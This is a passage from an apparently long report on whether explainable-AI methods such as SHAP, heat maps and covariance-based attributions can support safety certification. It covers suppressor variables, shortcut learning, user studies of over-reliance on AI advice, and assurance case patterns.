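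Real products probably contain many suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a patient's age, which a model may need because normal blood pressure depends on it, and the lighting or weather in a picture. The pedestrian detector could similarly use the brightness of the sky to correct for the camera's exposure.

### The covariance remedy and its conditions

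For the bearing monitor, a short calculation gives the right answer about the data. It takes the covariance of each input with the model's output over the whole data set:

$$\text{Cov}(x_1, f) = \text{Cov}(z + d,\, z) = 1, \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, f) = \text{Cov}(d,\, z) = 0$$

For any linear model, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives the same result. Here that matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the weights (1, −1) become (1, 0).

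Haufe and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers still use it. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to the connections between 400 brain regions because the prediction model's raw weights "cannot be directly interpreted".

The remedy works under conditions that an applicant should check:

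- **The relationships are linear.** Suppose two independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Together they determine the target, but each has a covariance of zero with it.
- **The model's output follows the target closely.** Training often penalises large weights, which might leave the monitor with f = x₁ − 0.8x₂ = z + 0.2d. The floor sensor's covariance with the output is then 0.2, although it is still unrelated to wear.
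- **The data represent normal operation.** If the engineers recorded the data while the neighbouring machines were off, they can't estimate how floor vibration affects the bearing sensor.

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the sizes of the values because their plus or minus signs can depend on how the analyst labelled the classes, on the training penalty and on correlated sources.

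The remedy also describes the whole data set, so it can't explain an individual alarm. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to individual predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then uses the training cases near that input to estimate how each feature varies with the simple model's output.

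The researchers tested PatternLocal on synthetic images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which small block shapes against a noisy background determined the class. PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, plain edge detectors did about as well or better. The researchers also tuned every method against the known correct answers, which an applicant with a real product doesn't have. PatternLocal also needs many similar training cases in which the same thing appears in roughly the same place, a condition that brain scans may meet but street scenes usually don't.

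### Which methods give importance to unrelated inputs

Haufe and his co-workers have turned the problem into a formal test, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the target. If eⱼ is the importance of input xⱼ, then

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

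A method with this property may still give zero importance to an associated input, for instance because the model doesn't use it. But a single case where the method gives importance to an unassociated input, like the floor sensor, is enough to show that it lacks the property.

The bearing monitor is simple enough that we can work out what common methods return. The table shows their results when the sensors read 3 and 2, assuming that z and d are normally distributed.

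| Method | Bearing sensor | Floor sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, gradient or LIME | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP as usually computed, or Integrated Gradients from the average | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP that takes account of correlated inputs | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Smallest change that brings the output to 0 (counterfactual) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the input is shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the average replaces the input | 2 | 1 |
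| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Only the covariance gives the floor sensor zero. The first row also shows that a readable model doesn't solve the problem. Anyone can read the weights 1 and −1, but you can't tell what they mean for the machine without knowing how the sensors are related.

The row in which the average replaces each input is a simple deletion test. Removing the floor sensor makes the model worse, so an explanation that gives the sensor importance scores well. That is the right result for a test of faithfulness to the model, but it means a good deletion score can't support a claim about the data.

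Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived results like these for a more general problem. Their model has to tell two classes apart. One input carries the class signal plus noise, and the other carries only noise, which has a correlation of c with the noise in the first. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the weights of the best possible model are in the ratio

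$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In one of their settings, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5. The ratio is then about −1.01, so the unrelated input has a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the informative one. An assessor therefore can't avoid suppressors by looking only at the top-ranked inputs.

They found that gradients, SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance (the shuffling in the table) and partial dependence plots all give importance to the unrelated input when c isn't zero. Methods that give it none include the covariance remedy and two others that average the model's output over real cases with the same value of an input. These methods all use the correlations in the data, which the others mostly ignore.

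### A benchmark with a known answer

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The right half therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to help remove the distracting pattern from the upper left corner.

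In one experiment, researchers trained linear classifiers at five signal strengths and measured how well each method's importance scores separated informative pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right, and the covariance remedy came close to a perfect score. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP did only moderately well, even in a version that accounts for correlations. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distraction, than to the lower left corner, which held only the signal.

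The covariance remedy was bound to do well here, because the researchers built the data from the kind of linear pattern it recovers. They also say the effect of suppressors may differ considerably between applications, so the scores don't predict how badly SHAP would do on a real product. They recommend that users run simulations with known correct answers, using realistic data from their own field.

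### Heat maps that follow bright edges

For photographs, suppressors may not be the main problem. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heat maps reveal shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A well-known earlier study had found a photographer's watermark in a heat map for pictures of horses, and many people took this as proof that such methods show what a model has learned.

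The researchers used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks on three versions of them:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the mark was a useful cue.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

The networks trained on confounded pictures learned the shortcut. Their score for ranking dogs above cats was 0.92 on similar pictures and fell to 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced pictures scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

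With all five attribution methods, the watermark stood out for every network, although it should have stood out much more for the confounded networks if the heat maps reflected the shortcut. The watermarked area received about twice the picture's average importance, compared with about the average when the same picture had no mark. Depending on the method, the presence of the mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's relative importance, while whether the mark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area received the most importance from networks trained without watermarks.

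These figures show that an assessor can't use such a map to tell a dangerous shortcut from a harmless mark. They don't prove that the maps were unfaithful. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on pictures that had them, so the mark affected their output, and a faithful map could show that.

A further experiment is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. The researchers reversed the colour code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the mark. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel values, so the importance they assign depends partly on how the software stores brightness.

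In a second study, with 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been a clue to the class in training.

The team tested only one type of network, used each method's default settings, and left out LIME and Grad-CAM. The results are therefore a strong reason for caution about the five methods tested and a weaker one about heat maps in general. They still matter for the pedestrian detector, because reflective strips are among the brightest things in a picture taken at dusk. The developer's heat maps might have marked the strips even if the detector had ignored them, so the evidence that it used them comes from the editing test.

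### Expert checks, bias and causes

Experts can make mistakes when they check an explanation against what they know. Suppose a vibration engineer sees in the bearing monitor's SHAP values that the floor sensor has great influence. She knows that floor vibration doesn't wear out this bearing, so she rejects the model, although it is perfect. Experts can also make the opposite error and accept a heat map because it looks plausible. Both errors could be common, since many practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues relied on this check.

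**Finding bias.** Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marker is 10 in healthy women and 14 in healthy men, and that the disease adds 3. A model given the patient's sex can use a limit of 12 for women and 16 for men and classify every patient correctly. Its attributions would rate sex as important, which a regulator might take for discrimination. Without sex as an input, the model must use one limit for everyone, and any limit low enough to catch the women who are ill, at 13, also raises false alarms for the healthy men, at 14. Removing sex would therefore make the model less fair. The regulator would learn more from the error rates for each sex, with and without that input.

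A low attribution doesn't rule out bias. If a model never receives a person's sex, the ordinary SHAP value for sex is zero, but the model may still rely on other inputs that reveal it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how another version of SHAP can expose such proxies. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, then added body mass index to the explanation. The model had never used body mass index, but this version of SHAP gave it importance because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. They note that simply checking correlations can also find proxies.

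**Inferring causes.** The counterfactual for the bearing monitor is to raise the floor sensor's reading by 0.5. Shaking the floor to do this would raise the bearing sensor's reading by the same amount, so the model's output would stay the same and the bearing would be no healthier. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may correctly use a symptom to detect a disease, but treating the symptom might not cure the disease.

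The statistical association property doesn't solve this problem. In the confounded pictures, the watermark was associated with dogs, so a method with the property could mark it even though the watermark didn't make any animal a dog. In Pearl's terms, moving from association to intervention requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Sarpong and Commey write that users of attribution methods rarely state these assumptions and that the data satisfy them even less often.

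### Were attributions only meant to describe the model?

Defenders of SHAP can reply to this criticism that an attribution describes the model, and since the model does use the floor sensor, a method that hid this would be wrong. Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the application.

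Two experiments support this. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers set each applicant's most important features to their average values and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they ranked the features with the usual version of SHAP, which is true to the model, than with the version that accounts for correlations. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that accounts for correlations found more of the 40, because it shares credit among genes that vary together.

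The reply is right about some of the questions a certifier asks. In a failure analysis, an assessor wants to know what happens if a sensor breaks. If the floor sensor gets stuck at zero, the monitor's output becomes z + d. A badly worn bearing with z = 3 could then produce an output of 0.5 when d is −2.5, and the machine would keep running. SHAP correctly draws attention to the floor sensor. The covariance remedy, which the critics prefer, gives it an attribution of zero, and an engineer who relied on that number might decide that the sensor needs no backup, which would be dangerous.

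Certifiers ask some questions that nobody can answer from the model alone. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. Whether the effect is undue depends on why the model uses the attribute, which depends on how the attribute is related to the target and the other inputs. Fresz and colleagues' interviewees valued explanations for helping them understand the data better, but that also requires information from outside the model. An applicant who submits SHAP values to show that a model "relies on medically relevant features" is making a claim about medicine as well as about the model, and the model alone can't support the medical claim.

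Choosing the version that is "true to the data" doesn't prevent this failure either. In the bearing example, that version still assigns −0.25 to the floor sensor. It accounts for correlations among the inputs, but it doesn't test whether each input is related to the target.

The critics' definition of importance also has gaps. It considers one input at a time, so it excludes both inputs in the example where the target is their product. It works poorly for photographs, because a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere and no single pixel reveals much about whether someone is there. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that in non-linear settings it may not always be possible to divide inputs clearly into related and unrelated ones.

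The practical solution for an applicant is to run two tests and record both results. The first changes an input to see whether the model uses it, and the second is a statistical test on the data to see whether that input is associated with the target. Clark and colleagues point out that combining such tests can separate four cases, depending on whether the model uses the input and whether the input is associated with the target.

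| | Associated with the target | Not associated on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses it** | May be a cause, an effect or a shortcut; ask whether the link will hold in operation | May be a suppressor or matter only in combination; ask what it corrects |
| **Model doesn't use it** | May be redundant, or a sensitive attribute with proxies among the inputs | Probably irrelevant |

The floor sensor belongs in the upper right cell. The assessor should next ask whether floor vibration will always reach the bearing sensor in the same way. If a customer mounts the machine on rubber feet that halve the vibration reaching that sensor, x₁ becomes z + 0.5d, and the model's output becomes z − 0.5d. The floor sensor would then add noise to the monitor's output instead of correcting it.

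### Correlated inputs

Suppressors are a special case of a wider difficulty with correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues use the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each input has a mean of zero, and explain its output when every input is 1. The usual version of SHAP attributes 1, 2 and 3 to the inputs, whatever their correlations. The version that accounts for correlations gives the same values if the inputs are independent, but gives x₂ and x₃ 2.5 each if those two always move together. Both results are correct by their own definitions, so the assessor needs to know which version of SHAP the applicant used.

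Both versions have drawbacks. The usual one combines values that never occur together, such as a high speed with the engine off, so it describes the model partly by its behaviour in impossible situations. The other can give importance to an input the model ignores, as with body mass index. It also requires the analyst to estimate how all the inputs depend on one another, which is hard when there are many.

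Martin and Haufe propose a third version, causal context Shapley values, which measures what an input reveals about the target when the other inputs are set by intervention rather than observed. For the bearing monitor, it gives the bearing sensor 1.25 and the floor sensor 0, and the 0 is correct. The values no longer add up to the model's output of 1, so they aren't a breakdown of that output.

The main obstacle is that the analyst has to know the causal graph. Engineers can draw this graph for two vibration sensors because they installed the sensors. The method also assumes that each input means the same thing in every case, which isn't true of a pixel in a photograph. It is also slow because the analyst has to fit two models for each input in each combination with the other inputs.

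### When experts don't understand the process either

The breakfast example is easy to interpret correctly because we already know that a large meal doesn't prevent diabetes. If the feature were an unfamiliar protein instead of carbohydrate, the same negative SHAP values could mean that the protein protects against the disease or that the model uses it to correct another measurement. A doctor might want to develop a drug in the first case and should do nothing in the second, but the SHAP values wouldn't help her tell them apart. This may be partly why Fresz and colleagues' interviewees saw little potential for XAI where the underlying processes are poorly understood.

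Martin and Haufe tested their method on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph biologists have already worked out. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. On its own, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA. Ordinary Shapley values made its role look mixed or negative, while the causal version kept it slightly positive. The graph gives a reason to prefer the causal version, since PKC is connected to PKA through several colliders. Without the graph, a biologist would have had no way to choose between the two results.

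An algorithm can sometimes learn the graph from data, but only under strong assumptions. The driving experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues showed how easily this approach can miss real effects.

Expert review is also less reliable here than it seems. Haufe and colleagues warn that an expert could reject a correct explanation if the model has found a real pattern that nobody knew about. An expert may also look for and find familiar structures in a heat map, and become more confident in a mistaken belief. An experiment is a better check: if SHAP values suggest that an unfamiliar protein matters, a laboratory can change its level and measure the effect on the disease. Until then, the safety case should describe the suggested relationship as a hypothesis and base its claims on how well the model performs on patients whose data were not used to develop it.

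## When do explanations help experts communicate, and when do they mislead?

An explanation can start a useful conversation between people with different expertise even if it proves nothing about a disease or a machine. People interviewed by Fresz and colleagues rated communication between AI experts and domain experts as a use of explanations with high potential. The evidence for this use is mixed, and its value depends largely on whether anyone can check what the explanation suggests.

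### Three conversations in certification

The first is between the developer and a domain expert. If a developer reports that a bearing monitor is right 97% of the time, a vibration engineer can judge whether that is good enough, but she has nothing specific to correct. If he adds that the model relies mostly on a sensor she knows to be loose, she can object. *Explainable AI* (2026) proposes building certification partly on this kind of exchange, with domain experts and regulators checking whether a model relies on physically meaningful features. Such an objection should be tested before it is accepted, because the expert may be wrong, as the engineer who rejected the floor sensor was.

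An assessor who talks to the developer usually has test results already, and needs to find out in which conditions they no longer apply. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that shows in readable terms how operating conditions affect the reliability of a car's perception system. Its developers used it to identify conditions in which perception works reliably, and built an assurance case that connects this evidence to the safety of the whole system. An assessor given only an average miss rate can accept or reject it, but one who learns that the detector is unreliable in low sun can ask how often the car will drive in low sun and what it will do then.

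Test scores help least after an accident, because they describe thousands of cases and the investigator has one. According to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), investigators establish a chronology to identify contributing factors and the probable cause. Proprietary designs and a lack of training in automated driving make this harder. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of an automated car and another car that collide while both turn left at a junction without signals. There may be no witnesses, so a stored history of the car's actions and explanations could help show which party made the wrong decision. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) is more cautious and calls the observations, road rules and signs in such a record "clues". That word seems better, because the written reasons produced by NVIDIA's driving model often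 stayed the same when its path changed.

Investigators and developers also need different explanations of the same failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates explanations that help people reproduce a failure from those that help them avoid it. Suppose a pedestrian detector missed someone in glare and rain, and either condition alone would have caused the miss. Glare is then a sufficient explanation, because an investigator can reproduce the failure by recreating the glare. But a developer has to deal with both conditions to prevent the failure, because the rain would still cause a miss if she removed only the glare. If they don't say which kind of explanation they mean, they could agree that glare caused the miss and choose a repair that doesn't prevent it.

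### Faults that people found with explanations

The horse pictures mentioned earlier come from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector model, on a public set of 9,963 pictures. Both scored very well on the test set. For horses, the network's heat maps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the older model's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

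The team then tested the suspicion by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's confidence fell sharply and the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its classification from "car" to "horse". Recognising this fault took no special expertise once somebody had looked at the tag, because anyone can confirm that a source tag is not part of a horse.

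Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin and colleagues missed a second fault when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes of picture by eye. They then used software to group similar heat maps, and one group of aeroplane pictures stood out. The network was using the padding that the team had added at the edges to make the pictures square. In the aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing it had a strong effect on the network's output. An assessor given 20 hand-picked heat maps would have had little chance of noticing this fault.

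The case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) is closer to certification because medical knowledge mattered. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the approach of published models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from publications and websites and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so the models could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. The first sign of trouble came from an ordinary test, in which the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

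The test didn't show why, so the team computed saliency maps. These often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters labeling the left or right side of the body, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use those other regions to assess COVID-19. The team also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and it frequently added or removed the same letters.

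To check the finding, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with the letter typical of positive images and fell with the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the region around the collarbone to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggested that the models used the patient's position.

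DeGrave and colleagues give another reason why an assessor shouldn't rely only on tests at new hospitals. Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also worked in the second data set, so a model that used them could pass an external test for the wrong reason. Explanations helped the team identify possible shortcuts that they could not have found from the scores alone.

Shortcuts can also be detected without explaining the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If the sharpness classifier can distinguish positive X-rays from negative ones, the data contain a sharpness shortcut. The method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in one popular COVID-19 data set and none in three others. However, someone has to think of each cue before the method can test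 for it.

### Would other people have found them?

Published cases are mostly successes, so they can't show how often people look at an explanation and miss the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this directly. They trained models to rely on an artificial cue and asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. One group knew that there might be a misleading cue. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and these are the median ratings for the faulty model:

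| What participants saw | Not warned about a cue | Warned about a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based explanations | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little less willing to recommend the faulty model, but a rating of 3, meaning undecided, would not stop a product. Only people who had both a warning and a concept-based explanation tended to reject the model. In the team's separate measurements, heat maps often marked a visible tag even when the model ignored it, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some post hoc methods may detect unknown cues.

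Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heat maps for pictures that contain the suspected cue, and for the output that the cue should favour. This works only if someone already suspects a cue. A domain expert may be the best person to suggest one, which is a good reason to involve her before the developer chooses the pictures.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Even developers may understand explanation plots less well than they think. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The task was to predict from census data who earned more than $50,000, and the researchers had built six common problems into it. The participants found 2.5 of the problems on average, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

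In one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, so the predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. Another saw the jump but used the plot to justify it instead of suspecting a fault, remarking, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A survey of 197 data scientists gave similar results. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a single-prediction plot meant, and 1.9% could do so for the two other kinds of plot. Some participants saw plots that presented the least important features as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it ready for deployment about as often as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a favourable deployment rating. More experienced participants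 read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants read the curves of the readable model more accurately than the SHAP plots.

This matters to an assessor because a manufacturer would send these people to explain its SHAP values. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several other studies, with both practitioners and lay users, also found misuse and too much trust. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers 3,735 interactions between analysts and AI systems explained with Shapley values. The explanations consistently raised the analysts' confidence but did not improve their performance.

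### Clinicians and wrong outputs

Jabbour's team tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In a randomised study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions with X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps as explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The roughly 2-point difference between the biased model with and without heat maps could easily be due to chance, although the results are also compatible with a benefit of up to 7 points.

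The explanations showed the bias by marking irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that this was wrong, but they may have treated the heat map as help with the diagnosis rather than as a reason to doubt the model. They also had no way to edit the X-ray and run the model again.

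The best positive result comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 factory workers looked for defects on circuit boards, and in the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions. Everyone received an AI score, and half also received a heat map. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless cases, by 7.7 points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists.

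Heat maps helped the factory workers separate correct from incorrect outputs. The radiologists improved because they followed correct outputs more often, but they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong outputs with heat maps, compared with 57.7% without them. The results therefore don't support the claim in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which cites them as evidence that heat maps help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

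In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made participants more likely to follow correct advice but no better at overriding wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found the same pattern when 46 physicians answered medical questions using language model advice with and without a supporting citation. This study counted correct advice only where the physician's first answer was wrong, and wrong advice only where the first answer was right.

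| Study | What was added | Followed correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | Heat map | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Heat map | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy* | Supporting citation | 34% → 77% | 92% → 35% |

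Average performance can improve while a safeguard gets weaker. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and radiologists behave as in the second row. Without heat maps, they get 652 of the other 900 right by following the model and 58 of the 100 right by overruling it, for a total of 710. With heat maps, the figures are 739 and 51, for a total of 790. They make 80 fewer mistakes overall, but the number of model errors that nobody catches rises from 42 to 49. If a safety case relies on the radiologist to catch the model's errors, the relevant comparison is 42 against 49. The drop from 57.7% to 50.8% in the share of model errors caught may be chance, but it doesn't support a claim that heat maps make oversight safer.

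Averages can also hide differences in how explanations affect people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations brought it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant change, though the clinicians' confidence rose slightly. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without, and what the researchers knew beforehand about their age, experience and attitudes did not predict who would benefit.

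*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported a positive effect. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance, one by adding deliberate friction to the decision and the other by showing contrasting explanations.

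### What about assessors?

There seems to be no controlled study of certification assessors or safety engineers. For driving, *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that researchers have not yet rigorously explored how explanations affect safety. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls for evaluations with the people who would use the explanations.

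The closest evidence comes from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), in which experts discussed explanations of decisions under the EU's data protection law. One participant thought SHAP helped people understand the model, while two thought it might mislead them. Others found the SHAP plot uninformative or too difficult. These are opinions from a small group, and an assessor with an engineering background might read the plot better.

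Safety assessors may find a fluent explanation especially persuasive when it uses the terms of the standard they apply. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) suggests this risk for AI systems that check websites against an accessibility standard, but nobody has tested it yet. The paper proposes giving reviewers bare verdicts, verdicts with explanations, or verdicts linked to the recorded evidence, and comparing the results. Researchers could do the same with safety cases, but they would need to plant faults in some of them. Otherwise, the study would measure only how much assessors like the explanations.

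### What separates success from failure

The clearest difference between explanations that help and those that mislead is whether someone can check them independently. Lapuschkin's team could cut out the source tag, and DeGrave's team could swap the letters. A factory worker who saw a bright patch on a circuit board could look there for a missing component. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had no comparable way to check the model. But being able to check an explanation helps only if people do it. Physicians could look up the citations they were given, yet citations made them much less likely to resist wrong advice. In a certification project, the developer and the assessor should therefore agree on how to check an explanation when they discuss it, and record the result of the check alongside the explanation.

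Shared vocabulary helps people notice that something needs checking. The warned participants who rejected the faulty dog classifier had an explanation that used named concepts. In several of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, explanations based on concepts or examples also did better than heat maps, though many of the 51 were weak. Some clinicians in Nicolson's study found the explanations confusing, possibly because the model did not compare images the way they do when estimating age by eye. For a car, experts can probably discuss "low sun" or "wet road" more easily than a list of pixels or internal features. But familiar words can also make a weak claim sound settled, as in the accessibility example.

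Experts also need time to read an explanation, and how much depends on the task. The factory workers took about five seconds per board with or without heat maps, because the question was simple and the answer was visible. SHAP plots are harder to read. One of Kaur's participants complained that they seemed made for fast thinking although every detail required slow thinking. The participant also found it hard to evaluate a plot without a hypothesis, and wanted a tool that could answer follow-up questions. Developers could send the plots before a meeting and ask the domain expert to write down what she expects to see before looking at them, which would make it harder for her to invent a reason for whatever appears.

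Short training may not be enough. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, but most still couldn't describe the plots. Asking people whether they understand can't replace testing them, because in one study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding. A manufacturer could include a few false explanations in the training and count how many its staff reject.

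Explanations seem to work better when people need them. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted them more for complex decisions, such as distinguishing between easily confused diagnoses, than for simple ones, such as assigning a bed. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as one of the more reliable, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. EASA's attributes of relevance and level of abstraction reflect the same concern. An assessor could ask for explanations only where a specific claim is in doubt.

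### Why lay users gain less, and when they don't

The people Fresz and colleagues interviewed saw little potential in explaining models to lay users. Lay users can't easily use explanations to find faults in a model because they don't know which features it should rely on. For example, a heat map that marks the diaphragm is suspicious only to someone who knows that radiologists don't look there for COVID-19. Lay users also usually have no access to the model or to a colleague who could run a test.

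Explanations that only show people where to look may help non-experts as much as experts. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and their detection of defects by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. These differences are too small to show that the workers gained more. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which explanations helped people who were not experts in the task, while experts did not improve significantly. The experts may already have known where to look.

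Inexperienced staff are also more easily misled when the model is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment tested advice without explanations, so it can't show whether an explanation would have helped. But two of the clinicians interviewed about alerts thought that junior staff need explanations most, and junior staff may also be the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong. A hospital that gives them heat maps should also make sure they can consult a senior colleague.

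## How much weight can an explanation carry in a safety case?

A safety case has to state which claim an explanation supports and why. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for this purpose, with blanks that the applicant fills in.

### The interpretability pattern

The top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The applicant specifies the model, what "interpretable" means for it, and the context (setting, time and audience). Supporting claims cover the method, the context and the format of the explanation.

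Ward and Habli fill in the pattern for an eye-disease system like the one in the AMLAS guidance. One neural network turns a scan into a map of the retina, and another turns that map into a diagnosis. The table adds questions an assessor could ask.

| Claim | Evidence for the eye system | What an assessor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The method gives the right type of insight | The two steps resemble how clinicians work | Does the safety claim also depend on what happens inside each network? |
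| The method is faithful enough | The diagnosis comes from the map that clinicians see | Who checked the maps against the scans? |
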